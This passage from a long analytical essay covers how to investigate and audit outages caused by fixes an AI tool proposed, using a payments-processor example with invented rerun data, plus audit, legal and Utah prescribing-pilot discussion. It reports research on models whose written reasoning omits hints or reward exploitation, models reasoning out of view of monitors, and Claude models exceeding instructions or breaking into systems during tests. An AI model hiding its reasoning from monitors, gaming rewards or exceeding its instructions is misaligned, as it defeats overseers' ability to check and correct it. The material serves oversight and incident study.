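But the objection is strong when managers benefit from the vagueness. If reviewers write only that the retry limit had no ceiling, their review has the same weakness that Thompson criticised in the September 11 commission's report. They could instead write that the head of payments decided in March to leave out the ceiling, and record the reasons. Stating this fact needn't be an accusation. Bovens would still want some forum that could impose consequences, so the processor needs a separate process for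 misconduct, run by different people.

### What the review loses when an AI proposed the fix

A promise not to punish the engineer may produce an honest account of those 90 seconds, but it won't improve the AI tool's account, which is unreliable for reasons other than fear of punishment.

The tool may also give a different answer when it is rerun. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, the same input can produce different answers, because the supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the model's choice of word. A single rerun that produces a sensible answer is therefore weak evidence that the tool was working properly.

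The model may no longer be available, since developers retire old versions and a supplier can replace the model inside a product without renaming the product. Anthropic has promised to preserve the models it releases publicly, but an operator would need the developer's help to use a retired one. Context disappears even faster. Since the outage, somebody may have corrected the runbook, the tool may have added the incident to its own memory, and detailed database measurements may have expired.

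*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an even harder case. Agents with permission to act try to repair a complicated fault and make it worse before a person gets involved. That person has to understand the original fault and the agents' repairs together, possibly while the agents are still making changes. Reviewers of such an incident would need a timeline that separates each agent's actions from the system's automatic reactions to them.

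In one respect, however, an AI tool is easier to investigate than a person. Investigators can experiment by running the model a hundred times on the same inputs, with no information about the outcome. They can't do this with an engineer, because once she knows that the retries caused a five-hour outage, she can't make the decision again as if she didn't know.

### Whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer

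Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like the explanation that investigators want. To test whether it discloses what influenced an answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

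*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested whether AI models' explanations mention the hints used to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so detail is not a sign of accuracy. When models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

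Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In those runs, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

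Part of the problem may be what users see. A keyword count found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An approver usually reads the answer, and some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning. An operator that saved only the approval screen could therefore lose the text more likely to acknowledge the hint. Even the full reasoning text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions experiments on "Reasoning Theater", in which a model settles on its answer early and then continues to produce reasoning for show.

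These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint, because the written steps may still be the ones that led to the answer. Its experiments used small models, and the distinction is of little help in an incident review. If an old incident note steered the payments tool towards more retries, an explanation that leaves out the note may be true but will send the reviewers to the wrong place.

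How much reviewers can infer when an explanation doesn't mention something depends on how often the tool's explanations mention real influences. Suppose the reviewers think there is an even chance that the note influenced the tool, and the tool never mentions a note that didn't influence it. If its explanations mention real influences 39.7% of the time, an explanation that omits the note lowers the chance only from 50% to about 38%. If they mention them 89.9% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. These rates come from exam questions with planted hints, so an operator would have to measure its own tool's rate on incidents.

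### What interpretability tools can and can't do yet

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In principle, this could reveal an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that one of its aims was to work out why a model took a harmful action. The team argued that this doesn't require a near-complete understanding of the model.

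A year later Anthropic's team reached a similar position. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Explaining those mechanisms completely has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in the monitors it runs on its own systems. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

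The need for these tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Newer models may therefore produce better fixes while leaving a poorer record of how they reached them.

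An interpretability tool needs access to the model's internals, so the processor couldn't use one on a closed model. It would have to ask the model's developer to run one, and the developer has an interest in the result. If the developer reported that the model was "thinking about" a previous incident, the processor's investigators should treat this as a lead. They could test it by removing that incident from the inputs and running the model again.

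### Evidence to preserve

None of this is possible unless somebody saves the inputs quickly, ideally before anyone updates the tool or edits the runbooks.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the supplier's own instructions | The task and limits the tool received |
| Retrieved documents, in the version the tool read | Whether old or irrelevant text misled it |
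| Every tool call (a command or query) and its result | What the tool saw and changed, and when |
| The exact model version and its settings | Whether a rerun tests the same model |
| The tool's active permissions and how it logged in | What it could have changed |
| The approval screen and the time of each click | What the approver knew |

Some of this belongs to the AI supplier, which may regard its instructions as a trade secret. The processor should secure access in the contract, because the supplier has reason to delay after an outage. The governance professionals Elsayed and Jones interviewed often valued "decision traces", which record the reasoning and tool calls behind an action, more than plain logs of inputs and outputs. They are right to value the record of tool calls, but the experiments on explanations suggest investigators should test the recorded reasoning before relying on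 it.

A company with good records can still miss incidents when it searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which a first scan had found signs of internet access. The wider search found nothing else as serious. An operator could similarly find gaps in its own review by preparing the records for somebody outside the company.

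### Rerunning the payments case

Suppose the processor saved everything. Its investigators build a copy of the payments system, isolate it from the live one and rerun the tool on its original inputs. Recorded results are enough as long as the tool runs the same queries as before, but the copy has to return a realistic result for any new query.

One rerun isn't enough, because a failure may occur only some of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which a Claude model took actions beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs. If each rerun independently had the same chance of doing so, there would be a 31% chance that five reruns all missed the behavior, and a less than 1% chance that twenty did.

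The processor's investigators therefore run the tool 100 times on the original inputs and 100 times after each single change. The results below are invented.

| Inputs | Runs that proposed more retries |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 62 of 100 |
| Old incident note replaced with an unrelated one | 11 of 100 |
| Warning about retries and database load added | 24 of 100 |
| Instruction to restore service quickly removed | 57 of 100 |
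| Newer version of the model | 60 of 100 |

The first row shows that the tool usually makes this proposal in these circumstances, so the answer was not a fluke. The old note, which described a network fault that more retries had fixed, has the largest effect. Replacing it reduces how often the tool makes the proposal by 51 percentage points, give or take about 11. If the tool's explanation on the day had mentioned only rising timeouts, a reviewer who trusted it would never have looked at the note.

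The instruction about speed may have had no effect, because a difference of five points could easily arise by chance in 100 runs. The newer model does no better than the old one, so the processor can't solve the problem by accepting the supplier's next update. The warning helps a lot, but the tool still proposes more retries in nearly a quarter of runs, so the warning is a poor substitute for a ceiling.

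The investigators replaced the note instead of deleting it because shortening the prompt could itself change the answer. They should also test some changes in pairs. If two old notes both recommended retries and either alone was enough to mislead the tool, replacing one at a time would not change the answer, so each would look harmless.

The result gives the processor something to correct, even though it doesn't show how the model turned the note into a proposal.

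### Whether the fix or the permission was decisive

The investigators still need to know whether the retries caused the outage. They replay the recorded traffic on the copy 20 times for each combination of changes.

| Change applied | Replays in which payments stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Restart only | 1 of 20 |
| More retries only | 17 of 20 |
| Restart and more retries | 20 of 20 |

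The retries caused most of the damage. A cap on the retry limit would have prevented almost all of these outages, whoever chose the limit, because it would have reduced the combined fix to a restart. In that sense the permission was decisive, as Amazon argued about its December interruption.

Engineers also had the permission, so the investigators need to know how often people would have used it. They give the evidence to 40 engineers from another company who haven't heard about the outage, and three raise the limit (7.5%). They give another 40 both the evidence and the tool's proposal, and 26 approve it (65%). Because the tool makes the proposal in 62% of runs, the tool and an approver together raise the limit about 40% of the time. By the formula applied earlier to Amazon's interruption, 1 − *h*/*a*, about 81% of the risk is attributable to the use of the tool. With only 40 people in the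 first group, the true rate for engineers working alone could be as high as 20%, which would reduce that share to about half. Engineers may also be more careful when they know they are being tested.

On these results, the processor should answer for the missing ceiling and, at least partly, for the old note. The AI supplier has to explain why its tool applied advice about a network fault to an overloaded database and didn't show the approver where the advice came from. The engineer deserves relatively little blame, since most of the test group made the same choice, but somebody must still answer for an approval step that most competent people would fail.

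A full set of reruns would be excessive for a restart that caused a minute of downtime. The 500 runs of the tool would be cheap compared with a $3 million loss, and most of the expense would come from building the copy and finding 80 engineers.

### Candour and lawsuits

The review would be as useful to the bank's lawyers as to the processor's engineers, because it might reveal earlier incidents that would help the bank prove gross negligence. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including incident reviews.

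Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and it can cover what employees tell those lawyers. But the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The bank can still ask the engineer under oath what happened, even if the engineer's statement to a lawyer stays secret.

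A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but it rarely covers a routine review. In 2020, a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach. A law firm had supervised the work, but the court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report anyway. English law is similar. In *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1979), a widow won access to the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband, because preparing for a lawsuit wasn't the report's dominant purpose.

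Some companies respond with two investigations. Engineers write a short factual review, and lawyers direct a longer one that few people see. This arrangement makes sense as a legal defense, but it is a bad way to prevent outages because the most useful findings may never reach the people who set the tool's permissions.

To encourage repairs, American federal courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took afterwards. The processor can therefore add a ceiling without the bank using it as proof of negligence. But if the processor denied that a ceiling had been feasible, the bank could use the new one to show that it was.

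Destroying the evidence would be worse than disclosing it. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and American courts can penalise it for losing them. An operator could breach this duty if its tool automatically deletes traces after a few weeks, so someone has to turn off automatic deletion on the first day of the investigation.

*Restorative Just Culture* cites evidence from healthcare that honesty and disclosure cost less than denial and lawsuits, but it is unclear whether this carries over to software. A hospital can apologise to one injured patient and agree on compensation, whereas an admission by the processor could support claims from all its customers.

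### A protected investigator for AI-related outages

American law settles part of this conflict for aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, identifies the probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff, though they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. Federal law also bars litigants from using any part of the board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages.

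Courts interpret the protection as covering only the board's analysis and conclusions, so claimants can still use investigators' separate factual reports and gather their own evidence. The protection also doesn't give a pilot immunity from the aviation regulator.

Unlike the processor's own investigators, a similar body for AI-related outages could compare records from several companies. If the same tool had produced bad fixes at ten operators because it relied on old incident notes, each operator might treat its outage as a local mistake, and only someone with all ten sets of records would notice the pattern. The body could also require the AI supplier and model developer to provide retired models, hidden instructions and interpretability results, which operators cannot easily obtain.

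Outside reviewers now depend heavily on the companies they review. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects better terms in future. Even so, a reviewer who needs permission to publish can't settle a dispute like the one over the bank outages of November 2026.

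The United States tried something similar for cyberattacks in 2022, when the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts. In 2024 the board published a severe report on a breach of Microsoft's email service. But it had no power to compel evidence, some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the subject, and the government dismissed every member in January 2025. A permanent body would need its own staff and a basis in statute.

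There are also good arguments against creating a new investigative body. Plane crashes are rare and easy to recognise, while outages happen constantly and AI's part in them may be unclear until the investigation is over. The investigator would have to choose cases by the size of the outage, so it would spend much of its time on failures that had nothing to do with AI. NTSB investigations often take one to two years, by which time the model may be several versions out of date, although findings about permissions and approvals would stay useful for longer. Bank and grid regulators already have powers to investigate, so a new body could duplicate their work. Publishing details of failures could also help attackers.

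The most serious objection to barring the investigation's findings from court is that it hurts the people who lost money. An expert public finding that the processor was careless would help the bank, and would help a smaller customer that can't afford experts even more. Excluding it would therefore help the defendant most against claimants with few resources. Companies might also try to protect ordinary records by labeling them as part of the investigation.

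The balance seems best for very large outages, where one company's review is least likely to be enough, and only if the law limits what it protects. Interviews and the investigator's conclusions need protection because people would otherwise say less, but prompts, commands and approval records don't, since they exist whether or not anyone is candid. The bank could then show a court what the engineer saw before clicking Approve, but it would have to pay its own expert to explain why the tool proposed the fix.

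## How to audit a fix that nobody can fully explain

The processor could justify 500 reruns of its tool after a $3 million outage, but it couldn't justify that many for each of the 200 fixes the tool applies in a month. Most of those fixes seem to work, so nobody investigates them. An audit can cover them with less work, because auditors check whether the operator followed its own controls rather than reconstructing each decision. Auditors designed these checks for changes written by people, and some provide much less assurance when an AI writes the fix.

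### What auditors check today

Two kinds of audit matter most to a company like the processor. The first falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Because computer systems produce the accounts, auditors test how the company controls changes to those systems.

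A SOC 2 report is voluntary. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and customers such as the bank ask to read the report. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Neither audit is mainly about outages. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a fix that charged customers twice would probably matter more than one that stopped payments, because the double charges could put wrong figures in the accounts. SOC 2 always covers security, but the audited company chooses whether to include availability, so the bank should check that the processor did.

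In both audits, the auditors pick a sample of changes and ask for the evidence behind each one.

| Check | Evidence auditors usually accept | When an AI writes the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The right person approved the change before release | Still shows who clicked, but not whether they reviewed anything |
| Separation of duties | Different people wrote, approved and released the change | Means little if one model did several of these jobs |
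| Testing | Test results dated before release | Still works if the AI didn't also write the tests |
| Records | A ticket that matches the system's own log | Still works for commands, but not for the AI's stated reasons |
| Rollback | A written plan | Still works, especially if auditors watch someone carry it out |

Auditors often test about 25 changes from a whole year. If 5% of the processor's 2,400 fixes had no valid approval, a sample of 25 would still have a 28% chance of missing all of them. An AI tool can log every proposal, click and command in the same format, so auditors could use a short program to check that every one of the 2,400 fixes was approved before the change was made.

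That program would be useless if the tool logged in with an engineer's account, because every step would be logged as a person's. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want each agent to have its own identity, separate from any human's, and an unalterable record of its actions.

For a code patch, auditors should also ask who wrote the tests and when. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models mirrored the errors of the model that wrote the code, whereas human errors were more varied. Tests that existed before the incident are better evidence because nobody wrote them to suit the patch.

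### When one AI reviews another

An operator can formally satisfy separation of duties by having one agent write a fix and another approve it. Google's engineers require strict isolation between the agent that writes code and the agent that tests or reviews it. This stops the reviewing agent from adopting the writing agent's reasoning, but both may still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model.

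*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared self-review with review by a different model on 30 AI-written items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original model checking its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which would be a poor result for the only check on a payments system.

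Using several models doesn't make their failures independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same missile-interception program and ran each one on a million test cases. At least two versions failed in 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. When three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures. But many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and voting can't correct those. If the processor's instructions are only to "restore normal response times" and omit the load on the database, three models may all approve more retries.

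Ghanem proposes a ratio that an auditor could ask for. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the tool's own bad fixes by its miss rate on bad fixes from elsewhere. If a reviewing model misses 30 of 50 bad fixes that the tool produced, but only 15 of 50 that engineers wrote for the test, the ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. An operator that tested the reviewer only on the engineers' fixes would expect it to catch 70% of the tool's bad fixes, but it would catch only 40%. A ratio near 1 would be good evidence that the reviewer is independent of the tool. The operator has to measure the ratio again whenever either model changes, and separately for different kinds of fault.

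The test set should include good fixes too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers can reject correct code, that more detailed instructions can make this worse, and that the reviewers can defend wrong decisions with persuasive explanations. A well-written review therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked anything.

### Whether somebody has to understand the fix

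Some people think nobody should deploy a fix that no engineer can explain, even if it has passed every check. Tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of, while a good explanation also predicts what will happen in others. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), compares unexplained answers to borrowing. Each may be useful by itself, but they accumulate and can interact in ways nobody foresees. The mruby patch described earlier supports requiring an explanation, because an engineer who understood the patch would have seen that the compiler was still wrong.

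Others think verified behaviour is enough. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by comparing AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it reduces inflammation, and nobody yet fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Drug regulators require evidence from controlled trials but not a known mechanism.

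A convincing explanation can be dangerous. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In a large American trial reported in 1989, 7.7% of patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo.

The payments fix had the same weakness. Everyone involved knew what a retry does, and the tool's explanation for adding more retries was sensible. Requiring that someone be able to explain the fix would not have stopped it, but one realistic trial probably would have.

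The comparison with drugs is limited, though. A drug is the same substance for every patient, so a trial on thousands of people is evidence about the next one, but an AI tool may write a patch only once, for one system. Verified behaviour is therefore a much stronger argument for a repair that the tool makes hundreds of times, such as restarting a particular service, than for an improvised patch.

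An operator can also rely more on tests when it can undo any damage a fix causes. Suppose a tool lowers one server's limit from 1,000 requests a second to 800, and errors disappear without anyone knowing why. An engineer can restore the old limit in seconds, so it would make little sense to prolong an outage to wait for an explanation.

Suppose the tool writes a script that finds duplicate payment records, merges them and deletes the originals. It works on a test set of 1,000 records, but nobody can say how it decides that two records are duplicates. If the script is wrong about one record in 5,000, the test has an 82% chance of showing no errors. On ten million records, the script would destroy about 2,000. In this case, the people who demand an explanation are right, unless the operator can make the change reversible by keeping the originals for several months.

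Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for letting an AI act alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". But a fix can do serious harm before anyone reverses it, as the higher retry limit did. At $10,000 of loss a minute, an automatic reversal after one minute would have limited the loss to $10,000. The manual reversal came after more than four hours, which puts the loss above $2.4 million.

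A reasonable rule is that tests are enough when the operator can undo a fix before it does serious harm. Otherwise, somebody must understand how the fix works. Nobody needs to know why the AI proposed it in either case.

### What can stand in for an explanation

An operator that accepts an unexplained fix needs other protection. Each of the usual methods misses something.

*A trial in a copy of the system* is the most direct check. GuardedAct runs a simplified version, and in the processor's replays, the combined fix stopped payments in all 20 runs. But a copy may have older data, less traffic or different hardware, and it rarely includes the other companies' systems that the service depends on. Microsoft's July update passed its load tests because the tests concentrated on the wrong machines.

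Releasing a fix to a small share of traffic, which engineers call a canary release, tests it under real conditions but can miss problems that appear only at full scale. Suppose a payment processor handles 5,000 payments a second and its database stalls at 12,000 requests a second. If every payment fails and retries once, the database receives 10,000 requests a second. Allowing three retries on 1% of payments adds at most 100 requests a second, so the load stays below the limit and the canary release looks safe. Allowing three retries on every payment could raise the load to 20,000 requests a second, well above the limit.

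Larger steps would reveal the problem, but at 25% of payments the load could reach 12,500 requests and stall the database that all payments share. The processor should have watched the load as well as the errors. An engineer who multiplied the extra 100 requests by 100 would have seen the danger at the first step.

Automatic rollback limits how long a bad fix can do damage. It can't restore deleted data or undo a restart, and it only reacts to the measurements somebody chose. A slow memory leak might not trigger it for days. Requests already waiting in a queue can also keep a database overloaded after rollback restores the old setting. The older version may also be the dangerous one, as it was at Knight Capital.

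*Checks of properties that must always hold* are useful because ordinary software can run them. It doesn't tend to make the same errors as a language model, so it can catch some that a second model would miss. For example, the processor could require that no payment is charged twice, that debits equal credits, and that the maximum possible number of requests never exceeds what the database can handle. These checks can't catch violations of a property that nobody wrote down. During the outage, only the rule about requests would have blocked the fix, because failed payments don't create wrong entries and the accounts could still have balanced.

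Finally, the operator can give each unexplained fix an expiry date, by which somebody must explain it, replace it or remove it. This keeps a temporary repair from becoming a permanent part of the system that later changes depend on. But engineers may keep renewing the date, and removing a fix is a change that can fail. When the date arrives, a named person should take over the fix and test its removal in a copy of the system first. The fix shouldn't be removed automatically, because that could bring back the original fault.

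An expiry date also works only if engineers have time to study the fixes. Suppose the tool makes 200 fixes a month, 5% of them unexplained, and the processor's engineers can investigate six a month. The backlog then grows by four a month and reaches 48 after a year. The processor could limit the backlog to, say, 20 open cases and stop the tool from applying more unexplained fixes once it reaches that limit. Auditors can easily check the limit and count how many expiry dates engineers have extended.

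### What a run of clean fixes proves

Operators often point to a long run of successful fixes as evidence that a tool is safe. If each fix has the same chance *p* of failing, and the fixes are independent, the chance that *n* in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 fixes with no failures support a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%. An auditor who finds no problem in a sample of 25 changes can rule out only a rate above about 11%. One failure among 300 fixes raises the upper bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

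Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much each failure costs. If a failed restart costs $500, that rate costs an average of $5 per fix. If a bad retry limit costs $3 million, even a 0.1% rate costs an average of $3,000 per fix, so the processor would need a much longer record without failures or another safeguard.

The calculation is also easy to misuse. If the operator's checks detect only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean fixes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%. If the 300 fixes were the same ten repairs on each of 30 servers, and every repair on a given server had the same result, they count as 30 trials and support only a limit of about 10%.

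The inference is even weaker for a new type of fault. Suppose 300 clean fixes consist of 297 restarts and other routine repairs, and three increases in a retry limit. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% for retry increases. At the same pace of two a month, the processor would need more than 12 years to collect 300 of them. It could instead run hundreds of trials in a copy of its system, although replayed incidents are weaker evidence than live ones.

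A model update raises the same problem for every type of fix, because the clean record belongs to the old model. After 20 clean fixes with the new one, the upper bound is about 14%, even if all 3,000 of the old model's fixes were clean. Starting from zero is too strict if the two models behave alike. The operator can run both on a few hundred saved incidents and carry over more of the old evidence where they propose the same fixes. The operator also needs to know when the model has been updated. Song's records show which outside models the experiment requested, but not which versions the suppliers provided, and an operator's logs may have the same gap.

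### Utah's staged review of AI prescribing

A medical pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can loosen oversight based on the number of cases. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began letting an AI issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without an appointment. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the AI prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*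 (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly rather than monthly samples in the third.

In addition to the required count, the first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively, physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each move to the next stage in writing. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and must send the state monthly reports.

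By the 3/n rule, no serious adverse events among 100 patients supports a rate below 3%, and none among 500 supports a rate below 0.6%. But in the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so these rates reflect the AI and the physicians together. Serious reactions to acne creams are also rare no matter who prescribes them. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI is more informative, although 95 agreements out of 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

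An audit's result also depends heavily on whose agreement counts. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. The same decisions would therefore miss a 95% target like Nolla's before the second review and meet it after. An operator should decide before a trial who will judge the fixes and how to settle disagreements.

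Doctronic's pilot also shows that a stage can last longer than people expect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that physicians still had to authorise every request after about three months. It reports no serious safety incidents, but says that firm conclusions need more time. Staged review didn't satisfy everyone, and 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board raised concerns about the pilot in a letter. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

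The third stage at Nolla relies heavily on sampling. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were bad and caused no reported side effect, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. That may be acceptable for acne, where one mistake affects one patient, but it would be a poor way to supervise changes to a payments database, where one mistake can affect every customer.

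Utah has relaxed the review without reducing liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. AI suppliers' standard terms usually limit such liability.

The processor could adopt much of this for routine restarts. An engineer would approve the first 100, review the next 500 within a day, and then check a sample of the rest. A serious failure or a new model would return the tool to the first stage. The processor would need someone outside the team that runs the tool to approve each step, as the state does in Utah.

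### A sample audit record

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, list four kinds of record as a minimum: changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention. They also want a record of the agent's goals, limits and permissions from the moment it starts. Together, these records cover more than a usual change ticket and partly overlap with the logs that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk tools.

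The record below applies these ideas to the payments case. The times, dates and some details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Slow payments; database overloaded |
| Fix | Restart the database; raise the retry limit from one to three |
| Applied | 6 October 2026, 13:58, by the repair tool under its own account |
| Tool and model | Exact versions saved; model last updated on 21 September |
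| Inputs | Full prompt, database measurements, runbook and an old note about a network fault, all saved |
| Permission used | Change the retry limit, with no ceiling |
| Approval | Engineer on call, after 90 seconds; the screen did not allow partial approval |
| Second review | Another agent on the same model agreed; auditors gave this no weight |
| Earlier fixes of this type | Three retry increases, all clean; failure rate could be as high as 63% |
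| How the fix works | Understood: each payment can now generate up to four requests |
| Why the tool chose it | Partly known: replacing the old note cut the proposal from 62 to 11 of 100 reruns |
| Outcome | Payments stopped from 14:00 to 19:00; the bank lost $3 million |

The auditors then assess each control and assign the remaining work.

| Control | Result | Reason | Action, owner and deadline |
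|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Met on paper only | The engineer had too little time and could not reject half of the fix | Allow partial approval; head of engineering; 30 November |
| Separation of duties | Partly met | A person approved the tool's proposal, but no independent reviewer checked it | Measure a second reviewer on the tool's own bad fixes; head of risk; 31 December |
| Testing | Not met | Nobody tried the fix in a copy or on a small share of payments | Require a trial for any change that can add load; head of payments; 30 November |
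| Property checks | Not met | No rule compared possible requests with the database's capacity | Add the rule and a fixed ceiling on retries; head of payments; 16 October |
| Records | Met | The log matches the commands, and the inputs survive | None |
| Rollback | Not met | Nothing triggered it; staff restored the old limit at 18:20 | Restore the old limit automatically if the load rises; head of engineering; 31 October |
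| Explanation | Open | Nobody knows why the tool applied advice about a network fault to a database | The supplier must explain this by 6 January 2027; until then, the tool may lower retry limits but not raise them |
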